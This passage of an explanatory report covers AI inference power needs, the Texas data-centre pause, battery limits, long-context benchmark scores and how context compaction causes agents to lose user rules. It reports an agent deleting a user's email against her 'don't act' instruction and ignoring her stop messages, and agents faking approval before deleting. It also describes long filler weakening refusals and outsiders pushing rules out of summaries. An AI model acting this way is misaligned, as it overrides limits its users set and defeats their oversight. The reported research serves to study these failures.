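The rows come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Within the Microsoft estimates, though, raising the share of long queries from zero to 10% cuts the site's capacity by more than half, even if the number of requests stays the same. A product update that turns on reasoning by default or an attacker who sends requests designed to waste energy could suddenly cause such a shift.

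The site also needs enough power for its busiest hour. The Microsoft study assumes that demand averages 75% of its daily peak, so a site that can just meet the peak has spare capacity for most of the day. Better models, software and hardware can let a site answer more queries with the same power. Oviedo and colleagues expect these improvements together to cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, but they add that the savings may lead people to send more and longer queries.

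### Waiting for a grid connection

An operator who needs another megawatt may have to wait years for it. The queue is especially long in Texas. Developers there have requested more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The Texas grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July 2026.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects' power and water use, financing and ownership. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed a study to determine how much power each project in a first group could have, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the order covers every data centre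 in ERCOT's queue, whatever its purpose. Sites outside ERCOT's region, or with their own generators and no connection to its grid, may be exempt. By mid-August, the audit was to cover up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026).

The 474 gigawatts are requests, and a project in the queue may never be built. Short chat messages can't account for that much power. At 0.73 Wh per query, one project of 75 megawatts, the smallest size ERCOT's new process is meant for, could serve about 2.5 billion short queries a day, the figure Oviedo and colleagues cite for all of ChatGPT in July 2025. The rest of the requested power would have to be for training, agents and other heavy uses, or for projects that never open.

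Long-range forecasts are no firmer. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that, by some estimates, AI could use around 10% of US electricity by 2030. Oviedo and colleagues recall a forecast from 1999 that the internet would consume half of the US supply by 2010, when the actual share of data centres peaked at around 2%. (Their employer builds data centres and has an interest in calm.)

The Texas order does not disconnect data centres already running, so customers would notice it only later, if demand outgrows existing capacity. On-site generation is not a quick alternative, because gas plants and batteries also take years to build, as Chung and colleagues point out.

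### Power cuts, caps and swings

A power cut that backup supplies don't cover stops every request on a site and wipes the fast memory that holds the key-value caches. When the power returns, the servers must repeat the prefill for every open session, all at about the same time. The example server takes almost a minute to get all 11 of its 131,072-token requests generating again. Caches on solid-state drives, such as DeepSeek's, can survive the cut and shorten the wait.

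For an agent, a power failure can compromise integrity as well as availability. If the power fails after the agent sends a payment but before the program records the result, the agent may send the payment again after the restart.

In a shortage, an operator can also cap the power of each chip and keep everything running. Luo and colleagues tested this by lowering the limit on each GPU from 600 watts to 300 in steps of 100. For a single reasoning request, speed stayed the same down to 400 watts because memory was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, speed fell to a third of what it was at 400, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy. With four shared chat requests arriving every second, however, 300 watts was the most efficient setting. An operator who plans to rely on power caps in an emergency should first test them with the site's real workload.

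Power use can also change abruptly in normal operation. During the agent test, the two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and about 150 watts while it waited for a tool. Across thousands of independent agents, these swings would largely even out. But if a scheduled job starts all the agents at once, or they all resume after an outage, their power use rises together. A site that runs close to its power limit needs a reserve for these surges.

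### Phones, vehicles and field equipment

A battery turns the energy per token into a fixed allowance:

**tokens per charge = battery capacity in Wh × 3,600 ÷ joules per token**

*AgentStop* (2026), a paper about stopping agents early to save energy on consumer devices, cites measurements for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on an iPhone 14 Pro. Generating 100 tokens took about 3 milliamp-hours. The phone's battery holds roughly 3,200 milliamp-hours, or 12.4 Wh, so each token takes about 0.42 joules. A full charge would therefore be enough for about 106,000 tokens (12.4 × 3,600 ÷ 0.42) if the screen and radio used no energy.

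A phone's charge covers about 350 answers of 300 tokens, but only 15 reasoning responses of the length Chung's team measured. The coding tasks in Luo's test averaged about 51,000 output tokens, which would use half the charge, and a model small enough to run on a phone could hardly have completed them. A phone serves one person, so it can't spread its energy over many requests. In Chung's measurements, a B200 with a full batch ran a model sixteen times as large as the phone's and used about a third as much energy per token, though that counts only the GPU.

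Heat may limit a phone before the battery runs out. At 10 tokens a second, the model would draw 4.2 watts and the battery would last almost three hours. A phone has no fan, and its case can shed only a few watts before it becomes uncomfortable to hold, so the phone slows its processor. Long inputs make this worse. *AgentStop* shows a coding agent's power use on an Apple laptop spiking during prefill, then staying lower and steadier during generation. An agent that keeps reading new tool results therefore heats the device in repeated bursts.

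Larger equipment can run larger models, but these can drain a bigger battery just as quickly. A portable 500 Wh battery holds forty times as much energy as the phone's, but it would last for 60,000 tokens, or 21 minutes, at the 30 joules per token that Luo's server needed for single requests to a model with 27 billion parameters. Hardware designed for the field should use less energy than a server with two large processors and two large GPUs, but it would have to use many times less for the battery to last a working day.

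An electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery could power the same server for about 42 hours. Nearly all of the 1.4 kilowatts would become heat, about as much as a small electric heater gives off, and the car would have to get rid of it even when parked in the sun. Cooling is therefore likely to be a tighter limit than the battery in a vehicle. In a field radio with a built-in assistant, the battery is the tighter limit, because generating each token uses energy that the user needs for emergency calls.

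## How much of its context window can a model use reliably?

Even when an operator has enough memory, money and electricity to give a model a million tokens of input, the model may overlook or misuse much of that text. Its effective context, the length up to which it uses input reliably, is therefore often much shorter than its context window. This length depends on the task and on the accuracy the user needs, so no model has a single effective context.

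Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 with a million-token window, handles some long-context tasks much better than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports scores of 91.9% at 256,000 tokens and 78.3% at a million on a test of telling near-identical passages apart. On a test of following links through a network, the model scored 61.5% at 256,000 tokens. For a user who needs a score of 90%, its effective context is therefore around 256,000 tokens or somewhat more on the first test, and well below that on the second. A user who needs only 75% could use about the whole window for the first task.

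A task that depends on many facts can require higher accuracy on each fact than users might think. Suppose a security review depends on 20 separate facts in a long document, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model gets all 20 right in only 36% of reviews. At 99% accuracy per fact, that rises to 82%.

### Five kinds of test

In the simplest test, a model answers a question about one sentence (the needle) placed in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). In one example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, the needle is that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and the question is what the best writing advice from that classmate was. The question and the needle share most of their words, so the model can find the answer by matching words, and recent models get almost perfect scores on the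 standard version of the test.

A harder test words the fact differently from the question. In one example from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model overlooked the needle. Similarly, a clause that ties the supplier's fees to an inflation index answers the law firm's question about price rises without containing the words "price" or "raise".

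MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart in a long conversation. The user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about the sea, and the model then has to reproduce a particular one of the responses, such as the fourth poem. The hardest version has eight such items. The score is the average similarity between the model's output and the correct text, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were correct.

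In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. One task is a breadth-first search. If the list contains the links A to B, A to C and B to D, the model may have to name the points exactly two steps from A, which is only D. In an easier task, the model has to name a point's parents, which are all the points that link directly to it. The parent of D is B. The model can find parents in one pass through the list, but each step of a search depends on the one before. Checking who can reach a confidential database through nested groups and roles is much the same task as the search. Each answer gets an F1 score, which combines the share of named points that are correct with the share of correct points that the model named.

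The last kind of test uses agents. LOCA-bench keeps an agent's task the same while enlarging the environment it works in. For instance, an agent might have to find all unpaid invoices in a mailbox of 50 messages, and then in one of 5,000. The agent decides what to open, so the result depends on how well it searches as well as how well it reads.

### What the early tests found

Most early needle tests measured only whether a model could find a fact. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) showed that models made more mistakes when the relevant passage was near the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or end. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, added tasks such as tracing a variable through several assignments and answering questions from many documents. NoLiMa then removed the words shared by the question and the needle, and scores dropped considerably as the input got longer.

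The size of the decline varied even within one benchmark. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two of RULER's question-answering tasks. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on one task and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the other.

In July 2025, Chroma published its test of 18 models, including the leading ones of the time. The test used the same needles and questions at eight input lengths, varying only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell with length in all of the experiments, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models could answer even the difficult questions at short lengths, so the questions were not too hard for them. Chroma sells software that finds relevant passages and passes only those to a model,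 so it has an interest in showing that long inputs work badly. But it has published its code, and other researchers have found similar declines.

### Scores from 2026

The table shows results for models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. In the benchmarks' labels, "256K" means 256,000 tokens and "1M" means about a million, though in MRCR "1M" covers every prompt between 524,000 and 1,024,000 tokens. Anthropic tested its own models, and the MRCR scores for the Google and OpenAI models in Anthropic's table come from Context Arena, an outside evaluator. *Claude Opus 4.7*'s MRCR scores come from a summary of the model's system card by All Things How, a technology site.

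| Model | MRCR, 256K | MRCR, 1M | GraphWalks search, 256K | GraphWalks search, 1M | GraphWalks parents, 256K | GraphWalks parents, 1M | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 81.0 | 50.2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 41.2 | 95.1 | 71.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 76.9 | – | 93.6 | – | All Things How (MRCR), Anthropic |
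| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 85.9 | – | 99.3 | – | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | 24.5 | – | – | – | – | Context Arena |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 32.6 | – | – | – | – | Context Arena |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | – | – | – | – | – | Context Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 73.7 | – | 90.1 | – | Anthropic |

Almost every model with scores at both lengths does worse at a million tokens. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MRCR, but both of its scores are so low that the difference probably means little. Differences of a few points between models don't mean much either, since OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-5.2 on the same test where Context Arena measured 63.9%.

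GraphWalks scores also depend on how the tester words the questions and marks the answers. Anthropic found that the original marking gave a score of zero to a correct answer when no point in the graph qualified. The original instructions also left open whether a model should name the points at exactly a given distance or all points up to it. Anthropic corrected both, so its scores may not match those of a company that used the original version. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger graph, which makes the task harder. The fall from 61.5% to 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be due to length alone.

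Customers could not have reproduced Anthropic's longest GraphWalks tests. Half of the problems are over a million tokens long when counted with Claude's tokenizer, and Anthropic ran them using an internal setting that allowed inputs of that length.

The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports only ProgramBench, not MRCR or GraphWalks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode of up to a million tokens and 93% after five episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 80% and 90%.

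ProgramBench is closer to real work than a list of meaningless links, and Anthropic considers it a strong measure of long-context coding. But we can't determine a model's effective context from it, because the published scores aren't broken down by input length. Each episode also starts with a fresh context and continues from the code written so far. The improvement from 83% to 93% therefore shows that more work in new windows helps, but it doesn't measure how well the model uses a nearly full window.

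Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, far above Claude Opus 4.6's scores at a million tokens on either variant. If Google used comparable questions and scoring, the best models have become much better at this kind of task within a year.

### An upgrade that lowered a score

From Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor, the MRCR score fell from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million tokens and from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000. On this task, a customer who needed 75% had an effective context of about a million tokens before the upgrade and less than 256,000 after it, although the price per token and the advertised window were the same.

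The new model also had a new tokenizer. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page by the software vendor Morph that cites Anthropic's documentation, the same text takes about 30% more tokens on Opus 4.7 and later Claude models. A million-token window therefore holds only as much text as about 770,000 tokens did before. The new tokenizer makes every MRCR prompt longer, but it can't explain the fall. A prompt from the 256,000-token group grows to at most 333,000 tokens, and Opus 4.6 scored higher on prompts of more than 524,000 tokens than Opus 4.7 did on that group. A different reasoning mode is also unlikely to explain the fall, since Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% in one mode and 76.0% in another.

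Boris Cherny of Anthropic responded that the company had kept MRCR in the system card out of honesty but was phasing it out. He said this was because MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which in his view is not how people use long inputs, and because Anthropic cares more about applied work than about finding needles. He considered GraphWalks a better signal and added that Opus 4.7 had done very well on long-context code in internal tests.

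The GraphWalks results partly support him. In the search variant at 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 76.9%, up from 61.5% for Opus 4.6, but the score for finding parents fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. The upgrade seems to have lengthened the model's effective context for search while shortening it for finding parents. Anthropic also quotes a customer who found that Opus 4.7 had the most consistent long-context performance in its own research-agent test, though companies choose which customers to quote in their announcements.

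Cherny's reasons explain why Anthropic cares less about the score, but not why the score fell. His first reason is also weak for security, because near-identical items are common in real files, such as five drafts of the same contract or a firewall rule and its three older versions. An attacker who can add text to a model's input can create more of them. A company that uses a model to decide which version of a rule is in force has good reason to care about MRCR. It also can't assume that a score for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 holds for Opus 5.5, or that GPT-5.5's scores hold for GPT-6 Astra.

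### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

Researchers have proposed several causes for the decline, and their experiments hold different things constant. *Lost in the Middle* isolated the effect of position by keeping the input the same and moving only the needle, and found that models did worst when the needle was near the middle. Chroma placed its needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. Its task was simple, so position may still matter in harder ones, but it can't fully explain a decline that Chroma saw at every position.

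Chroma tested the effect of distractors, which are passages that resemble the right answer but are wrong, by adding one or four of them to the haystack. For a question about the best advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a high school classmate, and another gave the worst advice from a college classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. When they failed, Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which is much harder for a security team to notice.

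Surrounding text can make a needle harder to find even when it contains no competing answer. In Chroma's tests with a haystack of essays, models found needles about search technology more easily than needles about writing, which was a common topic in the essays. In a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic hardly mattered. Chroma considers two topics too few for a general conclusion.

Attention can also become diluted. Its weights always add up to one, so each additional token, even a meaningless one, can reduce the share left for the relevant tokens. Du and colleagues tested this by taking short problems that models normally solve and putting up to 30,000 tokens of blank space between the facts and the question. In one set of problems, the model gets the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them. The other three sets consist of school mathematics, multiple-choice questions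 and small programming tasks.

The researchers first checked that the models could still find the facts. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. With blank space instead of essays, accuracy mostly fell less, but Llama's still fell 48% on the addition problems, and a small Mistral model's fell 30% on school mathematics.

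In one of their examples, the model had to work out x3 from the statements x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. Without filler, it correctly answered 146. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, it repeated all the statements correctly and wrote that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and could not answer.

To remove dilution completely, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The models then had the same text as in the short version, with the facts and the question further apart, but their accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the addition problems fell 50 points from 97%, and the smallest loss for either model on any task was 7.9 points. In another experiment, the researchers put the blank space before the facts, so that the question came right after the facts. Accuracy still fell by up to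 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance. Their experiments rule out failed retrieval and distracting content as the only causes, but "length alone" may cover two effects. In the masked test, the model's attention was not diluted, but the facts were unusually far from the question. In the test that put the facts next to the question, the distance was normal, but the model could still attend to the blank space. Unfamiliar distances could explain the first result and diluted attention the second. The researchers link the decline to earlier work on a bias in the positions that models learn to handle during training. If they are right, better training could reduce the problem without a new kind of model.

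They also tried a remedy that fits their explanation. The model first recites the relevant passages, then solves the problem in a fresh request that contains only those passages and the question. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved by at most 4 points on the RULER tasks. The method depends on the first step, because any passage the model fails to recite will be missing from the second request.

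### Fixing bugs in 64,000 tokens of code

Of these studies, *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to security work, because finding a bug, like finding a vulnerability, often means connecting a line in one file with an assumption in another. The study used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works.

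Raju and colleagues first let models work as agents that could open files and run commands. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 31% of the bugs, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 fixed 30.3%, and Qwen3-32B fixed 15.2%. The sessions generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the agents solved these problems in small pieces and made little use of long inputs. Unsuccessful sessions tended to be longer. The length may have made the models perform worse, or hard bugs may have taken more steps, and the researchers say their data can't separate the two explanations.

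They then gave the models about 64,000 tokens of code at once and asked for a patch in a single answer. The input always contained every file that needed a change, so the models didn't have to search for them. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Many patches had impossible line numbers or tried to change files that didn't exist in the project.

GPT-5-nano is the only model that was run on both tests. Its score fell from 31% to zero, but the second test both lengthened the input and took away the agent's tools. A model that can't run its patch gets no error when a line number is wrong, and it might make the same mistake with 5,000 tokens of code. Without a single-answer test on short inputs, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to length. The study does show that a model can receive all the right files and still fail to use them.

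A malformed patch is a visible failure, but the same kind of failure in a security review can go unnoticed, because a report that omits a vulnerability looks just like a report on code that has none.

Giving a model more code can also make a correct answer worse. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a bug in which a program compared the number zero and a Boolean constant inconsistently. The model wrote a small, correct patch when its input contained only the faulty file, but began to redesign unrelated parts of the program when given more code. Unnecessary redesign is a risk in a security patch because every changed line can introduce a new vulnerability. The paper also found that extra code helped when the model needed it to understand or write the fix.

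### Do newer and larger models still have this problem?

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old, small or both. The two models in Du's masking experiment have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano was a budget model when Raju's team tested it. Larger models already did better in Du's own tests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every addition problem even with 30,000 blank tokens, and GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on the multiple-choice questions. (The results for Claude are hard to use, because the paper's text and table name different versions of the model and two of its four rows are identical.)

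Models have improved quickly since then, so the old percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model does today at 64,000 tokens. In the GraphWalks search at 256,000 tokens, Anthropic's scores rose from 44.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. The best models also fix far more bugs as agents than those in Raju's study. Anthropic reports 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the full SWE-bench Verified. A model of that class is very unlikely to score zero in the single-answer test, though the result doesn't show that Opus 5 can do as well from one long input, since agents can solve these problems in short steps.

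The objection is weaker for inputs near the limit of the window. Claude Opus 4.6 was neither old nor small when Anthropic tested it in February 2026, and its scores fell by 13 to 24 points, depending on the task, when the input grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. Its successor did far worse on MRCR. In newer models, the decline probably appears at longer inputs and on harder tasks than before, and Google's result for Gemini 4 Neon suggests that on some tasks it may now begin only beyond the window. A GraphWalks score doesn't show whether the same is true of finding a vulnerability in a million tokens of code.

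Small models are also still widely used because they are cheap and fast and can run on a company's own machines. A business may well use one to sort incoming email or scan logs for signs of an attack, and both tasks can involve long inputs full of near-identical entries. The results from small models are the relevant ones for such a system, and a good score for the same developer's largest model is little evidence of how the small one will perform.

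## Do instructions and safety rules survive a long session?

A model can lose its instructions as well as facts during a long session. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, to go through her email inbox. According to her post, quoted in Willison (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the program compacted the session to free up space. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process, and it began to delete her mail.

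Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune says the agent deleted the entire inbox, but TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* says it deleted or archived more than 200 emails.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the explanation that compaction caused the deletions to Yue herself. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). A lost instruction also can't explain why her stop messages had no effect, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. Afterwards the agent answered yes when she asked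 if it remembered her instruction, but that proves little because her question repeated the instruction (The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*).

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her weeks of trials were unlikely to reveal the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### What programs do when the window fills up

Some services reject an input that is too long, which stops the work but leaves every rule intact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model with a documented window of 400,000 tokens. OpenAI's service rejected all their inputs of about 300,000 tokens and some of about 250,000. The researchers suspect a hidden system prompt, but the documented window may include room for output. If the model's output cap is 128,000 tokens, like GPT-6 Astra's,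 only 272,000 would remain for input.

Other programs drop old text and continue. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of a company's own system, describes a first version that discarded old tool results whenever space ran out, which worked poorly. A program can also keep only the most recent messages, but this discards whatever the user said first, which often includes their rules.

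When a program compacts a session, a language model usually writes the summary that replaces the history. The system in *Building an internal agent* does this when the context window is 80% full. In Wang's tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the text they replaced. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long, so a longer session loses a larger share of its content.

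The summariser's instructions influence what it keeps. By default, Anthropic instructs it to include whatever would help continue the task, such as the current state and next steps. A rule like "wait for my approval" doesn't help an agent continue the task, so a summary can follow that instruction and still omit the rule. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but summaries written with it often omit them too.

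(Text can also disappear through a software fault, as when a caching bug erased an agent's reasoning.)

### Rules that are still in the window

A long input can change how a model responds to a harmful request, even if nothing has been removed. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful tasks that required simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account, with up to 200,000 random tokens added after the task. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of the tasks without this filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to its main text.

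With 200,000 tokens of filler, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in this test. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. These are models from 2025, and few real sessions contain 200,000 random tokens. Still, the results show that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones, and that it can change in either direction. People have also used very long prompts to weaken refusals.

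In some cases, the agent refused only after it had called a tool. An agent that declines to publish a false story may already have collected the material for it.

Rules from the user can also lose their effect while they are still in the context window. Wang and colleagues put a rule at the start of a 100,000-token agent session and later asked the model to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 46% when the session contained no rule. For two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, the rule changed that rate by less than two percentage points.

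All three models followed the rule at least 98% of the time when it came after a short summary of the session, directly before the question, so they could understand and apply it. The test doesn't show whether the shorter input or the rule's new position helped more, but either would fit the accuracy losses other researchers have found in long inputs.

The two smaller models followed the rule more often even after ordinary compaction than with the full history. Compliance rose from 46% to 60% for Qwen and from 39% to 46% for Gemma, although fewer than a fifth of the summaries contained the rule. A developer who uses a larger window to avoid compaction therefore keeps the rule in context, but the model may still not follow it.

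### Rules that the summary leaves out

Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails and OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The user asked the agent to suggest what to delete but not to act until told to. When the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the number fell to 13.

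The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary still contained the rule (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). These percentages are less certain than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

The 13 sessions with a repeated rule show that an agent can break a rule even when it is still in the context. In one, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

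The main part of the study tested 15 rules, such as "draft emails but let me send them" or "use metric units", in chats, agent sessions with tools, and long research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules. This average combines very different results:

- GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%.
- Four combinations of an open-weight model and a prompt kept about 9%.
- Two methods that did not use a language model to write a summary kept almost nothing.

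With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research tasks but only 6.7% in chats. The average chat session joined well over a hundred separate conversations, which is an unusual way to use a chatbot and may have made an early rule look outdated. But the open-weight models also kept at most 20% of the rules in the research tasks, where the sessions were not joined together. The researchers also collected 126 rules from real bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

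Rules survived more often in shorter sessions and when they were closer to the end. The table shows the results for agent sessions using gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt.

| Where the user stated the rule | Kept at 50,000 tokens | Kept at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle of the session | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

Users can make a rule more likely to survive by repeating or emphasising it. In one comparison, calling the rule an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repetition helped most up to about ten mentions and hardly at all after 30.

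Developers may not notice these losses, because the agent can still do its job. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed the task scores of models with million-token windows. After compaction, an agent can reread a specification from a file, but an instruction to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

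Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the length of 20 real sets of agent instructions five times in a row. They used the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt that asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word. Only 53% of the rules survived the first round, and 10% survived all five. Some loss was likely, because five halvings leave only about 3% of the original text. The researchers also cut off any summary that exceeded the length limit, which may have removed some of the missing rules.

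### Separating deletion from length

An agent may break a rule late in a session because the rule is no longer in its context window or because the session is long. Chen (2026) tested these explanations separately in *Governance Decay*. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on email to addresses outside the company, continued with unrelated work and ended with a request that would break the rule. With the full history in the window, none of the seven models broke any of the nine rules. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of cases.

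| Model | Broke the rule when nobody had stated it | Broke the rule after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

Chen points out that DeepSeek's model did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, and suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look normal. But each percentage comes from only 27 sessions, so the difference is six sessions.

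The most informative control used GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model never broke a rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence must have caused the violations. The control rules out length as the cause at 5,900 tokens, but Wang's results show that length can matter a great deal at 100,000.

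Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using five of the rules. As an agent, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases with its own summaries but in 53% with those from DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model broke it in 93% of cases with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. GLM-5.1 had no violations in the main test because it wrote good summaries, not because it was more cautious as an agent. An operator could therefore improve safety by changing only the model that writes the summaries. But good results with one program may not carry over to another. When GLM-5.1 worked with the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library, it broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs.

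The 30% figure also depends on the tight limit Chen deliberately set on summary length. In a separate test with different limits, models broke the rule in 7% of cases with 300-word summaries and in 28% with 15-word summaries. Few developers would summarise a session in 15 words, but cutting 100,000 tokens to 300 words is just as severe as cutting 5,000 tokens to 15 words. Chen's paper and Wang's are preprints, and neither tested the leading models of late 2026. Together they make a strong case that compaction can remove rules and that agents then break them, but their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

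Whether a model still follows a rule after compaction also depends on where the rule is stored. Many programs don't compact the system message, which contains the developer's instructions and comes at the start of the input. In Chen's tests with three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when a user had stated the rule in the conversation, as Yue had, by 45 when the rule came from the agent's stored memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool.

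### Why company rules fare worse

Five of Chen's nine rules were ordinary company policies, and four were general safety norms. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company policies and by 6 for the safety norms. The largest increases were for sending email in a language other than English (67 points) and sending it outside the company (62). Violations rose by 14 points for deleting data from a live database and by 10 for reading a secret access key. Violation rates did not change for disclosing a customer's social security number or turning off security logs.

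Models can follow safety norms more often than company policies even if summarisers keep both equally reliably, because developers train models to refuse many harmful requests and compaction doesn't change the weights. A model can lose the written rule against disclosing social security numbers and still refuse to disclose one. But its training doesn't cover a particular company's rule that purchases over $100 need approval, so without the written rule, the purchase looks like a normal request from the user.

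A company that tests its agent only with obviously dangerous requests may conclude that its rules survived compaction even though many have disappeared. The most reliable tests use requests that would be acceptable at another company.

### Outsiders who influence the summary

An outsider may be able to affect a summary through a file, web page or email that the agent reads. Chen tried two fixed methods of pushing a rule out of the summary. Across all seven models, the violation rates were 26% and 28%, slightly lower than the 30% without an attacker. But the rates rose for the two models that had resisted ordinary compaction, from 4% to 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash under one method and from 0% to 22% for GLM-5.1 under the other.

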